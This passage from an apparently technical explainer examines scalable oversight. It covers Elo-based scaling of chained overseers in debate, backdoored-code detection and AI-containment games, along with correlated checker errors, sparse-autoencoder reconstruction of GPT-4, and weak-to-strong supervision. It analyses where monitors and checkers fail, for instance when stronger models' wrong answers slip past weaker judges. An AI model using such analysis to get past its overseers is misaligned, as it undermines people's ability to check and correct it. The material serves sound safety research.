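The slopes matter even more as the total gap grows. The next table keeps each step at 200 points and the starting advantage at 300. In the last column, the overseer's slope is 1.5 and the overseen model's is still 1.

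| Total gap | Steps | Chain's success (equal slopes) | Chain's success (steeper slope for overseer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 41% | 49% |
| 800 | 4 | 17% | 38% |
| 1,200 | 6 | 7% | 34% |

With equal slopes, every extra 400 rating points multiplies the success rate by 0.41, so it approaches zero. Chaining still helps a lot, since a single step across 1,200 points would succeed only 0.6% of the time, but the shortfall from 100% success grows from 59 to 93 percentage points as the gap widens from 400 to 1,200. With the steeper slope, each new overseer has a larger lead than the last, and the success rate levels off at about 33%. This holds only until the overseers reach their upper plateau.

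### Success rates at a gap of 400

Engels and colleagues calculated success rates from the fitted curves, using the best number of steps for each task. At a gap of 400 points in general rating, the success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three tasks: a social-deduction game, a search for deliberate flaws in code, and a simulated attempt to contain an AI system. The rates declined further for stronger systems.

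Elasky and colleagues cite debate as the most successful of the four tasks at a fixed rating gap, but it closed the smallest fraction of the gap between random play and a perfect score. A judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, and measured from that 50% floor, debate closed only about 3% of the gap. Random play almost never wins the other three tasks, so their success rates of 9–14% are also roughly the fractions of the gap they closed.

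The guessing baseline also makes the formula inaccurate at large gaps. The formula gives a judge with an 800-point deficit a 1% chance of success, but the judge could get 50% by tossing a coin. The paper therefore predicts that success at debate will level off near 50%. The forum post says that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which can only be right for the other tasks.

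### Are the steps independent?

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. For the two-step chain with a 64% success rate per step, this gives 41%. The chain would succeed 64% of the time if the two steps always failed together, but only 28% of the time if they never did. Dependence between steps could therefore matter more than whether the chain has one step or four.

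*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when errors in a chain of models are positively associated, the chance that every model succeeds is at least as high as the product of their individual success rates. Such an association is plausible, since more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. But this similarity can also lower the success rate of each step if the overseer misses the same errors as the model it checks.

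Repeating a check also strengthens a step less when the checkers make similar mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses answers that must pass several checks. In one example, half of the answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times as many as with independent checks. The results are theoretical, but they suggest using different kinds of checks instead of more checks by similar models.

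A real chain could also do better or worse because a later overseer might notice an earlier failure, or an approved model might have a subtle flaw that makes it a worse overseer. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and acknowledge that such dependencies could compound or reduce errors. There is also no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

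### Do straight lines hold beyond the tested models?

The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. A gap of 400 is therefore an extrapolation, and the calculation assumes that no model reaches a plateau. Chess federations are more cautious about large gaps. For example, the international federation, FIDE, treats a difference of more than 400 points as exactly 400 (*Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, 2022).

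Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence on the slopes in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Averaged over all the problems, a model's skill at checking rose almost linearly with its own solve rate. But on hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on easy problems it improved fastest once the checker could solve about 90% of them itself. An overseer's slope therefore depends on the difficulty of the work, and people probably give stronger models harder work.

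In this study, wrong solutions were harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the Elo formula, that drop is equivalent to the checker falling about 400 points further behind. Stronger models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, so their wrong solutions were more convincing even though nobody had asked them to deceive the checker.

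Fewer wrong answers can get through even when the detection rate is lower, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose the weaker model is wrong on 60% of problems and the stronger one on 20%. At the detection rates above, the checker would approve wrong solutions on 19% of problems for the weaker model and 17% for the stronger one. The rating model leaves out this difference in error rates if it counts only contests in which the overseen model is already working against the overseer.

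### Is one rating enough?

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer in conversation, which may poorly predict how well a model spots errors or hides them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, summarises a review which found that a few favoured companies could privately test many versions of a model on the platform and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested as many as 27 versions in a single month. This practice inflates the ratings of the published versions, which distorts the horizontal axis of every fitted curve.

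Clark also points out that oversight depends on more than capability. A fairly weak overseer might control a much stronger model if it can take a hundred actions for each one the stronger model takes. A developer could change that ratio without changing either model's general rating.

Oversight seems to depend on the particular pair of players, but even accurate ratings are based on the assumption that a stronger player is stronger against everyone. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study favoured models whose answers resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. Similarly, the difference in solve rates didn't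 predict the gain from debate in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later test with a fixed debater, also shows why a success rate needs a baseline. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics before various judges. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance (p = 0.068). Under the rating model, 78.9% would be a good result for an overseer. Debate closed 37% of the gap between the judge's starting accuracy and 100% for GPT-5.2, and −43% for Claude Sonnet 4.

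## Reconstructing GPT-4's activations: a high fraction and a large loss in compute terms

The oversight methods discussed so far rely on a model's answers. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what a model computes internally, which could reveal problems that its answers don't show. Their version of the gap-closed fraction is called loss recovered. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows that it can be close to 1 even when the shortfall is large in compute terms.

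### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model represents each token (word fragment) as a long list of numbers, its activations. Each layer reads this list and adds its results to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. There is evidence that many activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, but nobody knows the directions in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns such directions, called features, from examples. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It processes each token as follows:

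1. The encoder compares the activations with every feature and gives each feature a score.
2. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by its score and adds up the results. This sum is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the features to minimize the squared difference between the activations and the reconstruction. Only a small number of features, k, are active for each token (32 in several experiments), so a person could in principle look at all of them. Some GPT-4 features responded to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. In the much smaller GPT-2, the researchers found a feature for profanity, and the model produced much less profanity when they forced the feature's value below zero.

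An explanation based on these features can only cover what the reconstruction contains. To find out how much the reconstruction leaves out, researchers run the model on a text, replace the activations at a chosen layer with the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. For GPT-4, the chosen layer was five sixths of the way through the model. The researchers then measure the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

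### Loss recovered

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and many other studies turn this test into a fraction. The formula in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is

loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss with reconstruction) / (loss after deletion − normal loss)

"Deletion" means setting all the activations at that layer to zero. The formula is the usual gap-closed fraction with the signs reversed, because a lower loss is better. A reconstruction that raises the loss more than deletion does gets a negative value.

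Measures with similar names can have different formulas. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate "recaptured" loss by dividing the normal loss by the loss with the reconstruction, without using the loss after deletion. If a model's loss is 1.2 normally, 1.344 with the reconstruction and 9.2 after deletion, its loss recovered is 98.2%, but its "recaptured" loss is 89%.

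### 98.2% of the loss, 10% of the compute

The GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues report this figure only in a footnote because they consider the measure too generous. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss. With reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

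Deleting the residual stream sets a lenient floor because the stream is the only route by which earlier layers pass information to later ones. After deletion, the remaining layers receive no information about the text, so the loss becomes very high and even a poor reconstruction does much better. A single attention or MLP layer (the two kinds of sublayer in these models) adds only a small part of the stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that removing one such layer's output therefore does far less damage than removing the stream. The same fraction of loss recovered can thus mean a much larger shortfall at one place in a model than at another.

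The floor for reconstruction is a language model with its activations deleted, which nobody would use, while a developer could at least get the floor in weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's score, without the method.

Near the top of this scale, small changes in score can also hide larger proportional changes in the unrecovered share. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised one autoencoder's loss recovered from 0.972 to 0.977. The unrecovered share fell from 0.028 to 0.023, a drop of nearly a fifth.

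### How both figures can be true

A hypothetical example shows how the 98.2% and 10% figures can both be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.2, and deleting its activations adds 8 to the loss. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of that increase leaves 1.8% of 8, or 0.144, so the loss with the reconstruction is 1.344.

Suppose also that a language model's loss is proportional to its training compute to the power of −0.05. This exponent is an assumption of the example, not a measurement on GPT-4. It means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, so even a small increase in loss is equivalent to losing a lot of compute. If L is the normal loss, P the penalty for deletion and f the fraction recovered, then

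equivalent share of compute = (1 + (1 − f) × P / L)^(−1/0.05)

In the example this is 1.12^(−20), or about a tenth. If a better model has a loss of 1.0, and the fraction and the absolute shortfall of 0.144 stay the same, the equivalent share is 1.144^(−20), or about a fifteenth. The setback in compute is therefore larger.

| Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Equivalent compute (normal loss 1.2) | Equivalent compute (normal loss 1.0) |
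|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.004% | 0.0008% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 98.2% | 0.144 | 10% | 7% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 28% | 21% |
| 99.5% | 0.04 | 52% | 46% |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 88% | 85% |

In this example, almost all of the useful range lies above 98%. An autoencoder that recovers 95% of the loss corresponds to about a ninetieth as much compute as one that recovers 99%, even though the two percentages look close.

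The results are sensitive to the exponent. A loss of 1.344 corresponds to 6% of the compute if the exponent is −0.04 instead of −0.05, and to 15% if it is −0.06. The example therefore shows that OpenAI's two figures are compatible, but we can't use it to work out GPT-4's actual loss or deletion penalty.

Changing the floor affects the result as much as changing the unit does. In the example, a model trained with 1% of the compute has a loss of 1.51. With that model as the floor, the gap is 0.31 instead of 8, and the same reconstruction closes only 54% of it.

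### What the compute figure leaves out

The 10% figure may understate how well the method can work. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-feature autoencoder until it stopped improving, so more training would probably have reduced the shortfall.

In other ways the figure may be too favourable. It measures how well the features predict text, not how well people understand them. For many feature activations, especially in GPT-4, the researchers couldn't find a single clear meaning. An explanation that used only the features people understand would recover less of the loss. All the experiments also used 64-token passages, which the researchers say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

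The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and a reconstruction can be much worse on some of them. When Lieberum and colleagues tested autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, the loss increased least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest the multilingual result arose because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. Someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would care more about the worst cases than the average.

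*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reconstruction errors could raise a model's loss several times as much as random changes of the same size. The autoencoder therefore seems to miss things that the later layers use, and a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small loss.

### Larger models need more features

OpenAI's scaling results mostly use squared error instead of loss. The researchers divide an autoencoder's squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. One minus this ratio is the share of variance recovered, which is another gap-closed fraction. Its floor is guessing the average activation, and its ceiling is a perfect reconstruction.

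To see how this depends on the size of the model being reconstructed, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of increasing size with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. They kept 32 features active and used a layer five sixths of the way through each model. Larger models needed more features for the same error. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so the error fell more slowly as the number of features grew.

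A worse exponent matters more when the target error is lower. Suppose the error is proportional to the number of features to the power −0.20 for a small model and −0.15 for a large one. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many features for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one.

So if the autoencoder stays the same size, the fraction of variance recovered falls as the model grows. To keep it constant, developers have to train larger autoencoders. The compute required rises quickly, because larger autoencoders also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65. If the compute per token is proportional to the number of features, an autoencoder with 16 times as many features takes about 100 times as much compute to train.

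Fixing the number of active features, k, at 32 may put larger models at a disadvantage. They may use more features at once to represent a token, in which case a fair comparison would let k grow with model size. But a person trying to understand the model would then have to examine more features for each token, so some of the difficulty would move from reconstruction to interpretation.

These results concern squared error, and the compute-equivalent figure covers only GPT-4. Within a single model, the loss rose predictably with squared error when the number of active features stayed the same. That relationship may differ between models, so the study doesn't establish how the 10% figure would change with model size.

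### A floor that more features don't remove

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error from the number of features, n, and the number of active features, k. With k = 32 and their published coefficients, it becomes approximately

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Adding features reduces the first term but not the second, which the researchers call the irreducible loss. This loss is a floor in the sense that it is the lowest error the autoencoder can reach, whereas the floor of a gap-closed fraction is the starting point. The table shows the formula's predictions.

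| Features | Reducible error | Irreducible error | Total | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 75% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the autoencoders that the researchers trained. The row for 16 million is also an extrapolation, because they left their largest autoencoder out of the fit. Raising k, the number of active features, from 32 to 128 reduces the irreducible part only from 0.20 to 0.18.

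With 16 million features, the formula gives 70% of the variance explained for 32 active features and 77% for 128, while the real autoencoder of that size recovered 98.2% of the loss. Much of this difference probably comes from the baselines. Variance explained is measured against guessing the average activation, which has a lower squared error than deleting the activation, the baseline for loss recovered.

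The researchers hadn't expected an irreducible term, because an autoencoder with enough features could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct all of them perfectly, even with k = 1. (Such an autoencoder would be useless for understanding the model, so perfect reconstruction isn't the goal in itself.) But the formula fitted the data substantially better with the term included.

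Their tentative explanation is that some parts of the activations have less structure than others, with pure noise as the extreme case. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random numbers. The error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on GPT-2's activations, so doubling the number of features removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. A component of the error that shrinks this slowly would look like a fixed floor over any range researchers can test.

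### The floor at other layers

OpenAI fitted its formula at one layer of GPT-4. In May 2026, Zaher and colleagues published the first study of how the scaling changes across layers. They used 844 autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

The benefit of adding features varied a lot between layers. It was low in the middle and last layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where OpenAI had chosen its layer. At that depth, the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value. If GPT-4 follows the same pattern, OpenAI's formula describes one of the layers where extra features help most, and it would overestimate their benefit in the others. This is a guess based on one point of agreement between two families of models.

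Most layers had autoencoders of only two sizes, which isn't enough to separate a floor from a slow decline, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate the floor at just six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where the activations had a higher intrinsic dimension and more curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways nearby activations vary. Curvature measures how far the surface they lie on bends away from flat.

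Curvature could put a floor on the reconstruction error because an autoencoder adds up a few straight directions. Near any one point, the possible sums form a flat patch, and the real activations would curve away from it. This would leave some error even if the activations contained no noise.

In the language models, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the researchers also created 150 artificial datasets in which they could vary each separately. For datasets with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly extra features reduced the error, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest size tested, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed the perfectly flat datasets almost without error.

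These experiments make curvature a plausible cause of the remaining error, but they don't prove that the error is irreducible. As the number of features grows, each flat patch can cover a smaller area, and over a small enough area the curvature hardly matters. Zaher and colleagues conclude only that extra features reduce the error slowly over the sizes researchers can train.

Another weakness of the estimates for the real models is that the larger autoencoders appear undertrained. Google DeepMind trained its autoencoders with 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens and those with a million features on 16 billion, but by OpenAI's rule for convergence, the larger ones needed about 60 billion. Undertraining raises a large autoencoder's error, which can make the curve flatten early and look like it has reached a floor. The artificial experiment avoids this problem because it used the same stopping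 rule for every autoencoder.

The study compares floors between layers of the same model. With two model sizes and three layers in each, it can't show whether the floor rises as models grow.

### Comparing model sizes in released autoencoders

Public collections of autoencoders now cover models of many sizes, but comparing sizes is informative only if the number of features, the number of active features and the position of the layer are the same. Layer position matters because in GPT-2, the increase in loss from substituting the reconstruction grew from layer to layer, even near the end of the model, where the squared error fell. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active features approaches the length of the activation vector. The autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* used well over 1,000 active features per token, so their 97% isn't comparable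 with results from autoencoders that used 32.

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) shows that an unmatched comparison can mislead. Its reconstructions improved from Pythia 70M to GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, the opposite of OpenAI's result. But the autoencoders came from different layers, and the average share of features active at once was over 100 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest. The paper attributes the improvement to this difference in sparsity.

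Gemma Scope, the collection behind the May 2026 study, is better matched but still incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues plot results for layer 12 of the 2B model next to those for layer 20 of the 9B model, both a little before the middle. Both models have a range of autoencoder sizes in common at these layers, but at most other layers they share only the size with 16,000 features. The 27B model has only one size, at three layers. The number of active features varies along each curve, so the curves should be compared at the same number of active features. The paper plots these results but has no table of loss or variance by model size.

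Lieberum and colleagues' main measure is the increase in loss rather than loss recovered, so it doesn't depend on the deletion floor. At similar shares of unexplained variance, this increase was consistently larger for the residual stream than for the outputs of single attention or MLP layers.

A second collection, Gemma Scope 2, comes closest to a proper test. Google DeepMind (2025) released it in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. For every model, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists residual-stream autoencoders with the same four sizes, from 16,000 to a million features, and the same targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features. They cover layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. However, the paper's main plot of reconstruction quality shows only the 1-billion-parameter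 model.

| Comparison | Number of features | Active features | Position of layer | Evidence on model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 family | varied for each model | 32 | same | larger models need more features |
| Gemma Scope | partly matched | varied | similar for the main plots | plots only, no trend reported |
| Gemma Scope 2 | matched | same targets | same | main plot covers one model |
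| Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 | not matched | not matched | different | none |

OpenAI's experiment is therefore the only one of the four that supports a trend with model size. Researchers could check the trend with the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, which cover a hundredfold range of model sizes. They would need to report each model's normal loss as well as the increase in loss, so that readers could convert the increase into compute.

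## Whether trends between models extend to people supervising more capable systems

In almost all the experiments described so far, one model supervises or judges another. Developers ultimately care about people supervising systems that are better at the task than any person. Predicting the fraction of the gap closed in that case from these experiments assumes that people make mistakes roughly as small models do, and that future systems will learn from those mistakes roughly as today's large models do.

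### Reasons to expect the trends to carry over

Experiments between models are easy to repeat because, as Burns and colleagues point out, researchers can use any pair of models and any task with known answers, without waiting for people to label data. This lets them measure a trend over many model sizes. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging.

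The extrapolation may not have to go very far. OpenAI's plan was to align a moderately superhuman model and have it help align more capable ones. In the paper's example, supervision might only have to bridge four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and its experiments covered seven. But nobody knows where a person belongs on a scale of training compute, so it's hard to say whether four orders of magnitude is enough.

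The supervisor may also need only to draw out what the model already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) by having models decide which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task they do much better than people. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, while a Llama model trained on correct labels reached 80.5%.

The researchers then had the model label the examples itself. Their algorithm searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. With these labels the model reached 79.7%, which closes 96% of the gap between the annotators and the ceiling. The human score comes from only 100 test examples, but the fraction would still be about 95–97% if that score were off by five points in either direction.

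Prompting the model with 48 human-labelled examples failed to bring out its full ability. This is weak evidence about human supervision in general, because only 53.8% of those labels were right, barely better than guessing. On a set of preferences about chat answers, training on real human labels gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for training on the model's own labels.

Other results in the same study show that a model's knowledge isn't always so easy to elicit. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance, because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. In one experiment, human labels also compared more favorably with the algorithm when the model was more capable. When the researchers trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons, human labels did slightly worse than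 the algorithm with Claude 3.5 Haiku but better on average with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%.

### Future models may be better at imitating people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they get much more practice at predicting what people will say than at predicting a small model's answers. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that a superhuman model trained on human labels might learn to answer as a person would, mistakes included, and that their experiments may underestimate this problem.

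The kind of mistake in a supervisor's labels can matter as much as the number of mistakes. In one experiment, some correct labels were flipped until the labels were exactly as accurate as a weak model's. One version flipped random labels, and another flipped the labels of the longest questions. The students' results varied widely even though the accuracy of the labels was the same. Students learned the question-length rule much faster than they learned a weak model's real mistakes, and with random flips they often kept improving throughout training.

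A small change in how much students imitate their supervisor could reverse a rising trend in PGR. Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and students always repeat 95% of its correct answers. A student that copies half of the supervisor's mistakes scores 77%, and if its ceiling is 85%, its PGR is 0.68. A larger student might have a ceiling of 90% but be better at predicting the supervisor, and so copy 70% of the mistakes. It would score 69%, for a PGR of 0.30, and fall 21 points short of its ceiling instead of 8.

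Some evidence suggests that models get better at predicting people as they grow. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and factual quizzes. The score is the fraction of the gap closed between a guess that spreads people evenly over the options and a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, closed 41% of the gap, and scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Scores also correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with those on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Current models are far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they probably predict people better too.

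But models that get better at predicting opinions and choices may not get better at predicting every human bias. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, evaluated 85 models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to 100. Predictions of survey answers and behaviour in psychology experiments improved steadily with compute. The exceptions included risk aversion and some of the shortcuts people use when learning, where models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters didn't noticeably improve with size even after finetuning on human data.

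This is reassuring if supervisors' mistakes resemble those biases, but less so if they come from common misconceptions, which appear all over the internet. Neither study measured the mistakes people make when they check a model's work, such as overlooking a bug or trusting a confident explanation. A more direct test would be to train the same students on people's labels and on equally accurate labels from a small model, then compare how many mistakes they copy at each size.

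A model can also follow a person's opinion without being trained on that person's labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, using methods that rely on no labels or only on labels for much easier questions. Adding a sentence in which a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The character's agreement seems to have been more prominent to the model than correctness. The study didn't include weak-to-strong finetuning, so this is only indirect evidence about PGR.

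### The answers may already be in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues also worry that their ceilings were too easy to reach. During pretraining, their models had probably seen questions much like the test questions, such as simple science questions, along with good human answers. The students may only have needed to recall how a competent person answers and do the same. A superhuman system would have no such examples for the tasks where it is better than everyone. It would have to learn those abilities another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might not bring them out as easily.

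The image-recognition experiment from the section on chess, in which AlexNet supervised two stronger vision models, was an attempt to address this. The students had learned from images without category labels, through a method called DINO. The researchers then trained them on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and tested them on another 10,000.

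The weaker student recovered 58% of the gap and the stronger one 42%, so students can beat their supervisor on a task even if they have never seen an answer to it.

This experiment answers part of the objection by showing that weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model picked up without labels. It doesn't show how much the language results benefited from human answers in the pretraining data, since there was no comparison with students that had seen such answers. People also do this task well and invented its categories, and an ability that no human has might be organised quite differently inside a model. The fraction of the gap closed was lower for the stronger student, so the experiment supports the existence of the effect much more than it supports the rising trend. Two students are too few to establish a trend in either direction, especially as they had different architectures.

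The blog-post task is closer in one respect to people supervising a more capable system, because the model was much better at it than the annotators. Even for this task, the pretraining data probably included many texts whose authors' gender was clear from the context.

### Correlated errors

A student can correct only the supervisor mistakes that it would not make itself. If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, students will have fewer mistakes they can correct, and the fraction of the gap closed could start to fall even if it has been rising. Researchers can measure this similarity on existing models, which they cannot do for most of the concerns above.

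*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of similarity called CAPA for multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. CAPA corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is about 0.65, with 0.64 from shared correct answers and about 0.01 from shared mistakes. If they agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42, compared with 0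 for independent models.

In the comparison of 130 models mentioned earlier, the researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of this rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

They also measured similarity before each of the study's 180 weak-to-strong training runs. Students that were more similar to their supervisors gained less (r = −0.85). Much of this comes from differences in accuracy between the two models. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. This remaining relationship may not be causal. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without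 making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler measure. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different developers.

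These comparisons apply most directly when supervisors and students are both models and improve together. With human supervisors, the result depends on whether models' mistakes become more like people's, and that trend could be different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* cites earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. But people may have less in common with a large model than a small model from the same family does. *CritICL* (2026) ranked the types of failure in weak and strong models, and the rankings were very similar within the Qwen family (a correlation of 0.91) and the Llama family (0.88). OpenAI's experiments used models from only one family, so on this point they may be too pessimistic about human supervisors.

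A supervisor can correctly answer some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. In the 180 runs, students got 42% of those questions right. A student that got every question right that either model did would have scored 89.2%, compared with the ceiling's 86.3%. Measured against that higher ceiling, the average PGR drops from 0.46 to 0.33, even though the students' answers are the same. People have a lot of knowledge that models lack, so the usual ceiling might also understate what a model could achieve with human labels.

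Correlated errors also limit how much a person gains from consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

### What an extrapolation would need

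A projection needs measurements at several gap sizes, and probably more than three. Suppose PGR is 0.30, 0.42 and 0.48 when the gap in training compute is two, four and six orders of magnitude. A straight line fits these points to within 0.02 and predicts 0.67 at ten orders of magnitude. A curve that bends downwards fits them exactly and predicts 0.42. If the gap in scores is then 40 points, the line predicts a shortfall of 13 points and the curve predicts 23.

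Researchers should also publish a prediction before they test the largest model, because it's easy to fit a curve to known results. This is feasible for some quantities. Ziems and colleagues cite a researcher who predicted the pretraining loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using runs with at most a three-hundredth of the compute. PGR is probably harder to predict, because it depends on three scores and varies a lot between tasks.

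*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why such tests are worth doing. It compares methods for estimating the capability of a model that is better than every reference model. All but one of the methods became less accurate as the model got further ahead of the best reference model. The exception uses a judge model to compare pairs of answers. But judges that predate reasoning models underestimated those models, so a change in how developers train models can break a trend that had held until then.

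Finally, at least some of the runs need human supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether the results look similar when, for example, third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. Adults would also work on tasks they do badly but that have known answers, such as difficult chess puzzles.

No study appears to have met all three conditions. The table shows how far some of them got.

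| Study | Gap sizes | Prediction tested on a larger model | Human supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | many, across seven orders of magnitude of compute | no, but they chose their settings without using GPT-4 | no |
| Engels and colleagues | many, up to 274 rating points | no, the predictions for 400 points remain untested | no |
| Wen, Ankner and colleagues | two Claude models trained on human labels | no | yes |

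Khan and colleagues also used human judges, but those judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see a text that the debaters could read, not because they couldn't have understood it. In the Anthropic trial, researchers did test a method from small models on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no measurable gain, but they had not predicted how large the gain would be.

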